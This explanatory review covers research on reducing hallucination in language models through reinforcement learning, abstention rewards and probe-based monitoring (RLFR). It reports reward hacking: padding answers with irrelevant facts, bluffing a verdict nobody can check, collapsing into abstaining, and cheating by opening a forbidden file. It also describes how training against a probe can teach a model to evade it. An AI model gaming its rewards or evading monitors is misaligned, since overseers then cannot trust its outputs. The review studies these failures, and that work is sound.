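VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. When annotators checked 320 claims against their search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Song, Kim and Iyyer noticed that the supported claims read like an encyclopedia, while claims that connect two facts were often unsupported because no snippet mentioned both. Counting inconclusive claims as unsupported makes benchmark scores less accurate. If the score is used as a reward, it also gives the model an incentive to state well-documented facts and avoid obscure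 ones or explanations.

The original program took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for training that has to wait for every grade. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by processing all the sentences at once, running the searches simultaneously and then checking all the claims together. This shortens the wait but hardly reduces the work. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar speed-up, from 234.5 seconds to 10.9, with about 33 searches and 334,000 tokens of input per answer in both versions. At that rate, grading four answers to each of Meta's 4,000 or so training prompts would take about half a million searches. Meta's claim checker ran on 32 H100 graphics processors, as many as the team used to update the model. (Probes, which RLFR uses as its reward, are much cheaper.)

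### The reward

For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, the reward is:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. The relevance bit $J$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

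Suppose one answer has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 50, of which 40 are supported. Leaving relevance out, they compare as follows:

| Answer | First term | Reward, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | Reward, $\lambda$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 supported | 0.909 | 0.933 | 1.149 |
| 40 of 50 supported | 0.784 | 0.821 | 1.156 |

The short answer scores well above the long one at the lower $\lambda$ and slightly below it at the higher $\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines whether 30 more supported claims outweigh 10 unsupported ones. With $\mu$ at 0.1, the value the team used, the relevance bit adds about as much to the reward as ten points of precision.

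The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also affects length. A single supported claim earns 0.50, ten out of ten earn 0.91, and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this rewards longer answers of equal precision even when $\lambda$ is 0. The formula also implies that an extra claim raises the first term on average if its chance of being supported is above $F/(T+1)$. For an answer with 7 of 10 claims supported, that threshold is 64%, so the model gains on average by adding a claim with only a 65% chance of being supported. Meta's main model was trained with $\lambda$ at 0, so this side effect was its only direct reward for detail.

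### From rewards to weight updates

The team first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. The model generated ten responses to each of 3,000 prompts, and the team trained it to imitate the response to each prompt with the highest factual precision.

The online stage uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes four responses to a prompt, and the scorer grades the answer in each. Training raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers that of responses below it. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, and the four responses get *advantages* of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same question, so it doesn't penalise the model for hard questions. The updated model writes the next group, so the training data reflect its current errors.

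For comparison, the team trained the same starting model with DPO on 3,700 pairs. Each pair was the two responses, out of ten, with the largest gap in factual precision, provided their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The length limit was meant to keep DPO from teaching the model to be brief.

### DPO compared with online training

The results below are averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answer over the untrained model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

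| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
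| Online, all three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Online, all three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

DPO and the main online model have almost the same factual precision, at 67.8% and 68.1%, but the online model's win rate is 16.6 points higher. Online training may not be the only cause of this lead, because the DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone, whereas the online reward included the relevance bit.

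The run with a precision-only reward helps to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the reward. It beat DPO by 1.9 points on precision and 5.7 on win rate, which is roughly the algorithm's effect. Adding the relevance bit to the reward raised the win rate by another 10.9 points and lowered precision by 1.6, so about two-thirds of the lead in win rate came from the reward. The separation is imperfect because the DPO pairs were matched for length, while the online reward slightly favoured longer answers. DPO on pairs chosen for both precision and relevance would have been a fairer comparison, but the team didn't try it.

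A separate group, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), found a larger gap between the algorithms in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3-8B with DPO and with online training, using VeriScore as the signal for both. The share of incorrect claims in long answers was 76.2% before training, 66.9% after DPO and 51.7% after online training. However, their results section gives 61.9% for the untrained model, so the size of the overall improvement is unclear. Online training can evidently improve factuality more than DPO with a similar signal, but how much more depends on the model and the set-up.

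### Short answers and irrelevant facts

Chen and colleagues describe two ways to earn a high factuality score with a poor answer, one of which is to say very little. The imitation stage shows signs of this, since choosing the most precise of ten responses cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. The precision-only online run instead raised the number to 30.0, probably in part because of the extra 1 in the denominator.

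A model can also score well by giving accurate facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore would rate this answer as both precise and detailed, although it contains almost nothing about Wildes.

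The same thing happened more broadly when the team rewarded precision and detail without relevance. That run had the highest factual precision, 74.5%, and the lowest win rate, 36.9%. Anyone who looked only at factual precision and the number of supported claims would have picked it as the best model in the experiment. The team found that the model had inflated both measures with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

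The relevance bit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than before training, and its win rate fell back below 50% even with the bit on. The judge compares whole answers, so an answer that is good overall can earn the bit despite some padding. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with Meta's method, 36% of its biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. The weakness also affects measurement. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, factual precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method they tested that writes long answers.

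Chen, Asai and colleagues changed the reward to 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Padding an answer can't raise this reward, and each added claim could reduce it to 0. The share of incorrect claims fell to 45.8%, lower than with VeriScore as the reward. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a VeriScore reward that had no relevance bit. The verifier also reads the whole answer in one pass, which makes the check two to four times faster.

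The group reports that the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, although an all-or-nothing reward could be expected to make answers much shorter. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a 10-claim answer is free of errors 60% of the time and a 40-claim answer only 13% of the time. One likely reason the number held steady is a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The rule is also more lenient than VeriScore in one respect, because it accepts invented claims that the documents don't contradict.

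### How independent was the final score?

Meta's team used different models for training and evaluation, which RAG-HAT's own detector score did not. But the method of checking was the same:

| Part of the scoring | In training | In evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting and checking claims | Llama-3.3-70B | VeriScore's original fine-tuned models |
| Source of evidence | Google Search | Google Search |
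| Judging the whole answer | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
| Answer used for comparison | The untrained model's | The untrained model's |

The gain can't be due only to quirks of Llama-3.3-70B, since other models confirmed it. But if VeriScore as a method passes irrelevant facts or rejects obscure ones, that error affects both the training and the evaluation. GPT-4o's win rate is the best protection against this, because it revealed the padding that VeriScore missed.

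Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, citing the cost, which an earlier paper estimated at $4 per answer. But at that rate, checking 100 answers from each of two models would have cost about $800 and shown whether people also saw most of the 23-point gain in precision. In the RAG-HAT experiments, human annotators found a smaller improvement than the system's own detector did.

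The one example the team prints in full is encouraging but mixed. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invented a founder, an exact founding date and a riot, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out such details and gave an address and a founding year of 1736. Its reasoning includes a claim to have "verified" the address before, but it had no search tool to check it with. Its answer also includes some padding, such as the remark that the hospital, like many others, treated patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

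Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gain. Their training raised factual precision from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual prompts, but it reduced the number of supported claims on both. The model also lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA. However, they could run only a tenth of the published training, and they updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the full method, but it suggests that a scaled-down version isn't worth running.

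They also retrained four other factuality methods on the same Llama model, some with DPO or similar offline training and others with online training. Apart from two results on long answers, none significantly beat the untrained model. Offline and online methods performed about equally well, and what the reward measured mattered more than which type of training was used. That agrees with the breakdown of Meta's win rate.

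### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can leave a claim it isn't sure of out of a long answer, but on a short factual question its only alternative to guessing is to abstain. Most training for accuracy gives no credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn −1, guessing can raise the model's reward but never lower it.

In September 2025, another team from Meta and the University of Virginia first presented *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model with GRPO and gives abstention its own reward. A correct answer gets +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model abstains in one sampled response to a question and answers wrongly in another, a two-valued reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With three values, the abstention's reward is above the pair's average, so abstaining becomes more likely. If a third response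 is correct, it gets a higher reward than the abstention, whose probability then rises much less or even falls.

These values also set a standard of confidence. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p - 1$ on average by answering, so it should answer when $p$ is above 50%. Changing the reward for abstaining moves that point. The team tried three values with Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with retrieved documents:

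| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays if $p$ is above | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The model behaved as the arithmetic predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining because it produces the highest "truthfulness" score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But that score is the average reward when abstentions earn 0, so it favors the model trained with that setting. If each abstention counted as half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2. The right value depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, so a medical service would presumably choose a different value from a quiz app.

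### DPO, repeated DPO and online training

TruthRL also compares three ways of training. Plain DPO uses one fixed set of preference pairs. Iterative DPO makes new pairs from the updated model after each round, so it is partly online. The table gives averages over CRAG and three other question sets, with the models given retrieved documents. The shares of correct answers and abstentions in the DPO rows are calculated from the published scores.

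| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% | −16.4 |
| DPO | 41.0% | 7.9% | 51.1% | −10.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 7.0% | 48.7% | −4.4 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 8.7% | 45.7% | −0.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 24.0% | 31.7% | 12.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 16.4% | 42.8% | −2.0 |
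| Online, two-valued reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% | 4.5 |
| Online, TruthRL's reward | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% | 25.6 |

Each of the first three rounds of iterative DPO improved the model, but the fourth undid much of the gain. A developer would need a separate test set to know when to stop.

TruthRL and the model from the third round of iterative DPO answered almost the same share of questions correctly. TruthRL's whole advantage came from abstaining on many questions that the DPO model answered wrongly. Online training wasn't enough by itself. The model trained online with the two-valued reward gave the most correct answers but almost never abstained, and its truthfulness score was lower than iterative DPO's best.

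Judge models from three different families all scored TruthRL well above the untrained model on CRAG, with truthfulness scores of 35.6 to 39.7 compared with 1.9 to 6.5. Making the reward more elaborate did not help. In one variant, the team had the untrained model attempt each training question 256 times and gave a full point for abstaining on those it never got right. The average score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2. They suggest that a fixed list of questions the model can't answer goes out of date as the model learns.

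The quality of the verifier mattered far more. In the main experiments, a language model judged whether each training answer was correct. When the team replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model's share of wrong answers on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but its truthfulness score was −3.6, so it must have answered almost nothing correctly and abstained about 96% of the time.

### When training favours the safe option

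Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a way to predict such collapses. They study rewards that give a fixed score for a verdict nobody can check. For example, a model may be asked whether a program contains a bug. If it says "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the bug, but if it says "correct", no test can prove it right. A model that calls a buggy program correct therefore always earns that fixed score.

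Suppose the bluff gets a reward of $b$ and a confirmed bug gets $r$. If the model finds a working example with probability $p$, an honest attempt gets an average reward of $pr$. Training should favour honesty when $pr$ is greater than $b$. If $b$ is 0.3 and the success rate is 70%, the reward for a confirmed bug must be more than about 0.43.

The researchers tested this rule in seven set-ups, including logic puzzles, two code models and school maths. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed. Most runs well below 1 collapsed, but some just below it recovered because the model became better at the task while it still made honest attempts. On one set of logic puzzles with $pr/b$ at 0.95, all four runs with a real checker ended 68% to 85% honest. Four control runs, in which the reward for an honest verdict was random but had the same average at the start, all ended at 1% or less. A real checker helps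 because it rewards only valid attempts, so $p$ rises during training.

A larger reward for honesty isn't always better. With $pr/b$ at 3, the two code models reported bugs too often and recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. On the logic puzzles, it worked better to start with a large reward and reduce it once the model had improved. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the reduced reward, while models given that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

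For rewards like TruthRL's, the safe option is "I don't know", and collapse means that the model gives this response even to questions it can answer correctly. If the penalty for a wrong answer is $\lambda$ (not Meta's weight for detail), the rule predicts that the model will keep answering while $\lambda$ is below $p/(1-p)$. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a small Qwen model that got 70% of its answers to school maths problems right, which puts the limit at 2.34. With a penalty four times the limit, the model abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the limit, it still answered 94% of problems, because its accuracy rose quickly enough.

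The rule may also explain what happened with TruthRL's weak verifier. TruthRL's penalty is 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the verifier accepts more than half of the answers. Before training, about 53% of the answers Llama gave on CRAG were correct. If a crude check rejected one in ten of those, the acceptance rate would drop to 48%, and abstaining would have the higher expected reward. This is only a rough estimate, because TruthRL uses a version of GRPO that shifts the threshold somewhat.

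The Leon Wildes answer fits the same pattern. Facts about immigration law were almost certain to pass the check, unlike facts about one lawyer, so a reward that counted both equally favoured the general facts. But it is unknown whether the rule holds for long answers. Bottman and Oblomkov tested only models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on tasks with definite answers, often with a single run per setting.

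They also examined the activations of ten of the models that had collapsed into bluffing on the logic puzzles. A probe they had trained before the reinforcement learning and left unchanged still ranked the true and false cases correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the activations still contained the distinction that was missing from the models' answers.

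## RLFR: one set of probes that monitors, rewards and selects

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, published a system called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). It reduces factual errors in the long answers of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model that Google released in 2025. A set of probes reads the model's activations for evidence of whether its claims are true. The probes flag false claims as the model writes, supply the reward for training the model to repair them, and pick the best of several repairs at run time.

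RLFR's experiments combined the trained model with the run-time loop, which the EVER and RAG-HAT experiments never did. Training alone cut hallucinations by 10%, the run-time loop alone by 31%, and the full chain by 58%.

### LongFact++ and its labels

The questions come from LongFact++, which *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced for training probes of this kind. It expands an older set of 2,280 prompts about tenfold, with questions about famous people, landmark court cases and scientific references. Each prompt ends with a request for as many names, dates, numbers and other details as possible. The untrained Gemma makes about 64 checkable claims per answer, of which 17.5 are false. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer claims and fewer false ones.

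Obeso and colleagues label *entities*, such as names, dates and citations, instead of whole statements. An entity occupies specific tokens, so a probe can flag it as soon as the model has written it. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe separated false entities from true ones with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) The approach is weaker on errors that wrongly connect two real things, such as crediting a real engineer with somebody else's bridge, because neither name is false by itself.

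For RLFR, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, listed the entities in about 77,000 of Gemma's answers and checked each entity with web searches. It judged whether the entity was correct in context, so a real year attached to the wrong event counted as false. Gemini checked every entity twice, and Prasad and colleagues kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of about 5 million entities, 65% were supported, 23% were not, and 12% remained undecided.

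### Four probes

| Probe | What it predicts | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Monitoring |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false | Monitoring |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixed the error | Reward, selection |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdrew the right claim | Reward, selection |

The team trained the first two probes on Gemini's labels. To train the other two, they needed examples of good and bad repairs, so they had Gemma respond to each of the 1.14 million claims that Gemini had marked as false. They told Gemma that a student had written the answer and a grader had flagged one claim in it. Gemma could *maintain* the claim if certain the grader was wrong, *correct* it if it knew the truth, or *retract* it if unsure. In the bridge example, a correction might read "...actually, let me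 check that. The bridge opened in 1890, not 1882." A retraction might read "...now that I think about it, I'm not sure when the bridge opened."

Gemma had no search tool for this, so any correction had to come from the same memory as the error. Before training, it most often tried to correct the claim, doing so in 48% of cases, but Gemini judged only 15% of those attempts successful. It retracted 13% of the claims, and 69% of those retractions succeeded. It defended the remaining 39%.

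### The reward for a repair

During training, Gemma writes new answers to LongFact++ prompts and the two monitoring probes flag claims in them. The model then writes 32 possible repairs for each flagged claim. RLFR uses online reinforcement learning, comparing the repairs within each group as GRPO does, although high-scoring and low-scoring repairs of the same claim would also make natural preference pairs. Each of the 360 training steps uses 32,768 repairs.

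An untrained copy of Gemma first screens the repairs. Garbled text gets −0.2. A repair gets 0 if it is too vague about what it is changing, mentions the "student" or the "grader", or does something other than what it was labelled as doing. The rest are scored by the probes:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p_{\text{fix}}) \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65 \times \text{clip}(p_{\text{ret}} - \lambda)$$

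Here $p_{\text{fix}}$ and $p_{\text{ret}}$ are the probes' estimates that the correction or retraction succeeded, and "clip" limits a value to between 0.1 and 0.95. The factor 0.65 makes a good retraction worth less than a good correction. The penalty $\lambda$ rises when more than 40% of the valid repairs are retractions and falls when fewer are. If half are retractions in one step, $\lambda$ rises by 0.02.

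With $\lambda$ at 0.1, some repairs of the bridge's date might score as follows (the probe estimates are invented):

| Repair | Probe's estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1890, not 1882." | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "It opened in the late nineteenth century." | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| "I'm not sure when it opened." | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| "Some of that may be wrong." | – | 0 |

The second repair is true but less specific than the claim it replaces, and a stricter check caps the score for such repairs at 0.65. Without this cap, the model could get the full score by replacing every wrong date with a vague one.

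The formula also sets a confidence threshold, much as TruthRL's reward does. If a retraction would score 0.52, a specific correction has a higher expected reward only when the probe gives it more than a 52% chance of being right. A higher $\lambda$ lowers this threshold and encourages the model to try more corrections.

The penalty was needed because the model initially learned to retract false claims much more often than it fixed them. After 60 steps, it was successfully retracting 50% of the false claims that the monitor caught and fixing only 3%. Bottman and Oblomkov's rule would lead one to expect this preference for the safe option when retracting is easy and earns a high reward. By step 96, successful retractions had fallen to 21% and fixes had risen to 10%, presumably because $\lambda$ had started at zero and took time to build up. By step 360, the model retracted 36% and fixed 17%.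 The combined share, 52%, was almost the same as at step 60, so the later training mostly turned retractions into corrections. It also made the model's first drafts more accurate, which had not happened by step 60.

### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

Training a model on a probe's score risks teaching the model to evade the probe. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In RLFR, the model could keep writing false corrections but change its activations so that the probe rates them as true.

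The gradient shows where this could happen. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the score of a repair $y$ when the probe reads the model in training, whose weights are $\theta$. Training to raise the average score follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term changes which repairs the model writes. The second is a loophole because it raises a repair's score without changing its text. Prasad and colleagues close it by feeding the repair to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and running the probes on that copy's activations. The score then depends only on the text, so the second term is zero.

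In November 2026, another Goodfire team tested how much this matters. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was cheating every time within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated cheating, whether or not gradients flowed through the score. But when gradients did flow through it, the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing, whereas it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 when they did not.

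Blocking that gradient may matter more than freezing the copy. Fel and colleagues also trained two models to give fewer harmful answers. The original probe's AUC was 0.87 before training and 0.84 or 0.85 afterwards, whether the reward came from a frozen copy or from the current model with the gradient blocked. With a method that let the gradient through, the AUC fell to 0.64 on one model and 0.52 on the other, but that method also used a different type of probe, so the gradient may not explain the whole drop. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* expresses more concern about methods that keep retraining the probe than about methods that keep it fixed. In this test, however, refitting a probe after every update did little harm to the original probe as long as the gradient was blocked.

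Neither experiment involved hallucinations, but RLFR's results are consistent with both. The monitor caught 62% of false claims in the untrained model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. The reward probes also chose equally good repairs whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy. After training, an operator can therefore run only the trained model.

Even with a frozen copy, the model can learn to use wording that the probe overrates. The screening for readable text makes this harder, and so does a penalty for drifting far from a reference model, which is the original Gemma at first and the partly trained model from step 192. The repairs also improved when graded by Gemini, which did not supply the reward. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might still teach the model to fool the probes.

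### The loop at run time

As in EVER, the system checks the text while the model is still writing. The localisation probe marks out the claims and the classification probe scores each one. At the first claim with a score above 0.7, the model writes 32 candidate repairs. The system finds the most common action among them, then selects the candidate for that action with the highest score from the correction or retraction probe. It inserts this repair after the claim, and the model continues from there.

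EVER rewrites the faulty sentence, whereas RLFR leaves it in place and adds a correction after it. The user reads that the bridge opened in 1882 and then, in the same paragraph, that it opened in 1890. Prasad and colleagues count this as a resolved hallucination. Since the monitor raises about six flags per answer, a typical answer contains several of these corrections.

### Where the 58% comes from

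The test used 999 held-out prompts, about a quarter each on biography, medicine, law and citations. The figures below are averages over three runs, calculated from the published counts. "False claims left" counts the false claims that no repair resolved, plus any true claims that the model changed because of a false alarm.

| System | False claims left per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | – |
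| Trained model, no monitor | 15.8 | 10% |
| Untrained model, monitor and inserted repairs | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, monitor, repairs written but not inserted | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, monitor and inserted repairs | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, with the best of 32 repairs | 7.4 | 58% |

These results are strong evidence that the stages work better together. Training alone removed 10% of the false claims, and the loop with an untrained model removed 31%. Together, with only one attempt at each repair, they removed 57%, which is more than the 41% sum of the separate reductions. The extra gain makes sense because training taught the model to write the repairs that the loop needs.

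Selecting from 32 candidates added only about one more point, but the model then fixed 22% of caught errors, up from 18%. Most of the additional fixes replaced retractions.

Prasad and colleagues divide the full system's reduction into three parts. The trained model's better first drafts account for 10 points (1.8 false claims in an average answer), the effect of inserted repairs on the text after them for 35 points (6.2 claims), and the repairs themselves for 13 points (2.2 claims).

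The 10 points are surprising because the reward scored only the repairs, not the first drafts. The repairs averaged about 180 tokens in training sequences of about 3,500. Training the model to repair its own claims seems to have made it a little less likely to write false ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to train the reward probes had no such effect. With the loop switched on, the fine-tuned model achieved a 39% reduction, better than the untrained model's 31% but well short of RLFR. This comparison used a single run.

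### Why an inserted repair helps the text after it

The largest part of the reduction comes from errors that the model avoids making in the first place. One explanation is that correcting an error prevents later errors that would have built on it. If the model has just corrected the bridge's opening to 1890, it won't go on to describe a ceremony in 1882. Another is that phrases such as "actually, let me check that" make the model more careful about what it writes next, even on unrelated points.

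The results for the untrained model favour the second explanation. Its repairs resolved only 21% of the false claims that the monitor caught, but inserting them still reduced the number of false claims in the answer from 17.5 to 13.0. A failed correction can hardly prevent errors by supplying the right fact, but it can still signal that accuracy matters. Inserting expressions of doubt at random places, including after true claims, could separate the explanations, but none of the published configurations does this.

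The added caution didn't simply make the answers emptier. With insertions, the trained model's answers contained about 59 claims, compared with 64 for the untrained model, but the number that Gemini did not mark as false rose from about 46 to about 50. Some of these may come from the inserted repairs. The share of claims still false at the end fell from 28% to about 12%, a reduction of 55%, so the shorter answers explain little of the 58%.

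### Errors that the loop misses or mishandles

Even with the full system running, an average answer contains 9.6 false claims before counting the effect of the repairs. They end up as follows:

| Outcome | Per answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the monitor | 4.2 | 44% |
| Caught but mishandled | 2.3 | 24% |
| Caught and retracted | 1.9 | 20% |
| Caught and fixed | 1.2 | 12% |

The monitor therefore catches 56% of these claims. Of those, the model fixes 22%, retracts 36% and mishandles 42%, so about a third of all the claims are resolved and only one in eight is fixed. Better detection and better repair would help about equally. Catching every false claim, with repairs of the same quality, would resolve another 2.4 per answer, while perfect repairs of the claims already caught would resolve another 2.3.

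In one randomly chosen example of mishandling, the model invented a businessman named Sigmund Eisner as a party to *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case about taxing stock dividends. In its retraction, the model told the user that the case itself did not appear to exist in tax law. A user who believed this might disregard an important case, which could do more harm than the invented businessman.

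A claim can also count as "fixed" when its correction is vague. The model cited a 1984 book called *Machine learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, then corrected itself by saying that no such book existed and that Valiant had presented his main ideas in research papers. Gemini accepted this as a fix. The correction is true but doesn't name the famous 1984 paper that the user would need. Several other fixes in the sample replace an invented detail with a safe, general statement.

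False alarms are a smaller loss. The monitor's precision is 85% with insertions, so it flags about 0.9 true claims per answer. Before training, Gemma defended 38% of such claims when the loop was running. After training, it corrected or retracted all of them, because the reward offers nothing for maintaining a claim and the correction and retraction probes learned only from claims that Gemini had marked as false. Prasad and colleagues count each of these changes as a new hallucination, which HalluClean's revision scores don't do. Without these changes, the total reduction in hallucinations would be about 63%. A reward for defending true claims might recover some of this loss, though it could also lead Gemma to defend false claims again, as it did before training.

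### Probes compared with asking the model

The probes read Gemma's own activations, yet they select better repairs for its errors than Gemma does when asked to grade them in writing. In one test, the untrained model wrote 256 candidate repairs for each flagged claim. The repairs chosen by the probes resolved 34% of the false claims that the monitor caught, compared with 22% when Gemma graded the same candidates on a scale of 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, the team used Gemma's written grades as the training reward, and the model hallucinated more.

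Training helped more than selection, however. A single repair from the trained model, written under the same conditions, resolved 52% of the caught claims. This was well above the rate for the best of 256 repairs from the untrained model, and it took a tiny fraction of the run-time computation.

Probes are also cheap to run. Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps took 12.4 hours on 128 graphics processors and cost $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini grade the same repairs with web searches would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times as much.

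This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes, which came from Gemini's searches. Checking 5 million entities twice, in batches of ten, takes about a million requests, and grading the sample repairs took about 660,000 more. At the same price of $35 per thousand, the labels would have cost nearly $60,000. Including them, the saving for a single training run would be closer to a factor of five or six. Checking facts against the web is the expensive part, as with the search-based rewards in Meta's experiments, but RLFR does it only once, so the saving grows with every further run that uses the same probes.

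### Side effects

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had improved its score by becoming less useful. Without insertions, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, almost the same as the untrained model's 63.6. When Gemini compared the two models' answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, it preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time, which is effectively a tie.

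Both results are for the trained model without inserted repairs, a version that achieves only a 10% reduction. The comparison doesn't show whether readers would like an answer interrupted by half a dozen repairs. Some might welcome the honesty, while others would ask why the system doesn't remove the false claim before they see it.

On ten standard benchmarks, most scores moved by a point or less. The largest change was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The maths result is less informative because the test set-up probably failed to recognise many correct answers. The trained and untrained models both scored about 23% on the MATH benchmark, while Google reports 83.8% for the same Gemma model.

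Repeated insertions derailed about 3% of answers. In one, a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The model first inserted a successful correction, but later inserted a mistaken retraction saying that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and immediately retracting what it had said. The model was never trained on its own inserted repairs, and Prasad and colleagues expect that practice with them, along with a more capable base model, would solve the problem.

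### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the data for all four probes, then used the same prompts and search tools to score the trained system. It also judged the preference test. Any tendency it has to reject true but obscure claims would affect both the training and the score.

The team spot-checked more than 500 of Gemini's labels and grades by hand, but the paper doesn't give an error rate. The best available guide is Obeso and colleagues' audit of a similar procedure that used Claude 4 Sonnet. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

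Error rates like those would matter a lot because most claims are true. If they applied to Gemini's labels, about 8 of the untrained model's 17.5 "false" claims per answer would actually be true. Gemini's real error rate is probably lower, since RLFR required two matching verdicts and kept undecided claims separate, whereas Obeso and colleagues counted undecided claims as hallucinations. Even so, the close agreement between the three runs makes the size of the reduction look more certain than it is.

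A different grader could give a noticeably different result. Amatya and colleagues compared five other factuality methods and found that changing the judge model or the source of evidence moved the scores more than any of the training methods did. Goodfire has posted a selection of answers from before and after training online, with the flags and repairs highlighted, so outsiders can check some of the claims. A blind human check of randomly chosen answers would be more informative. At about 60 claims per answer, even 50 answers from each version would give people about 6,000 claims to verify.

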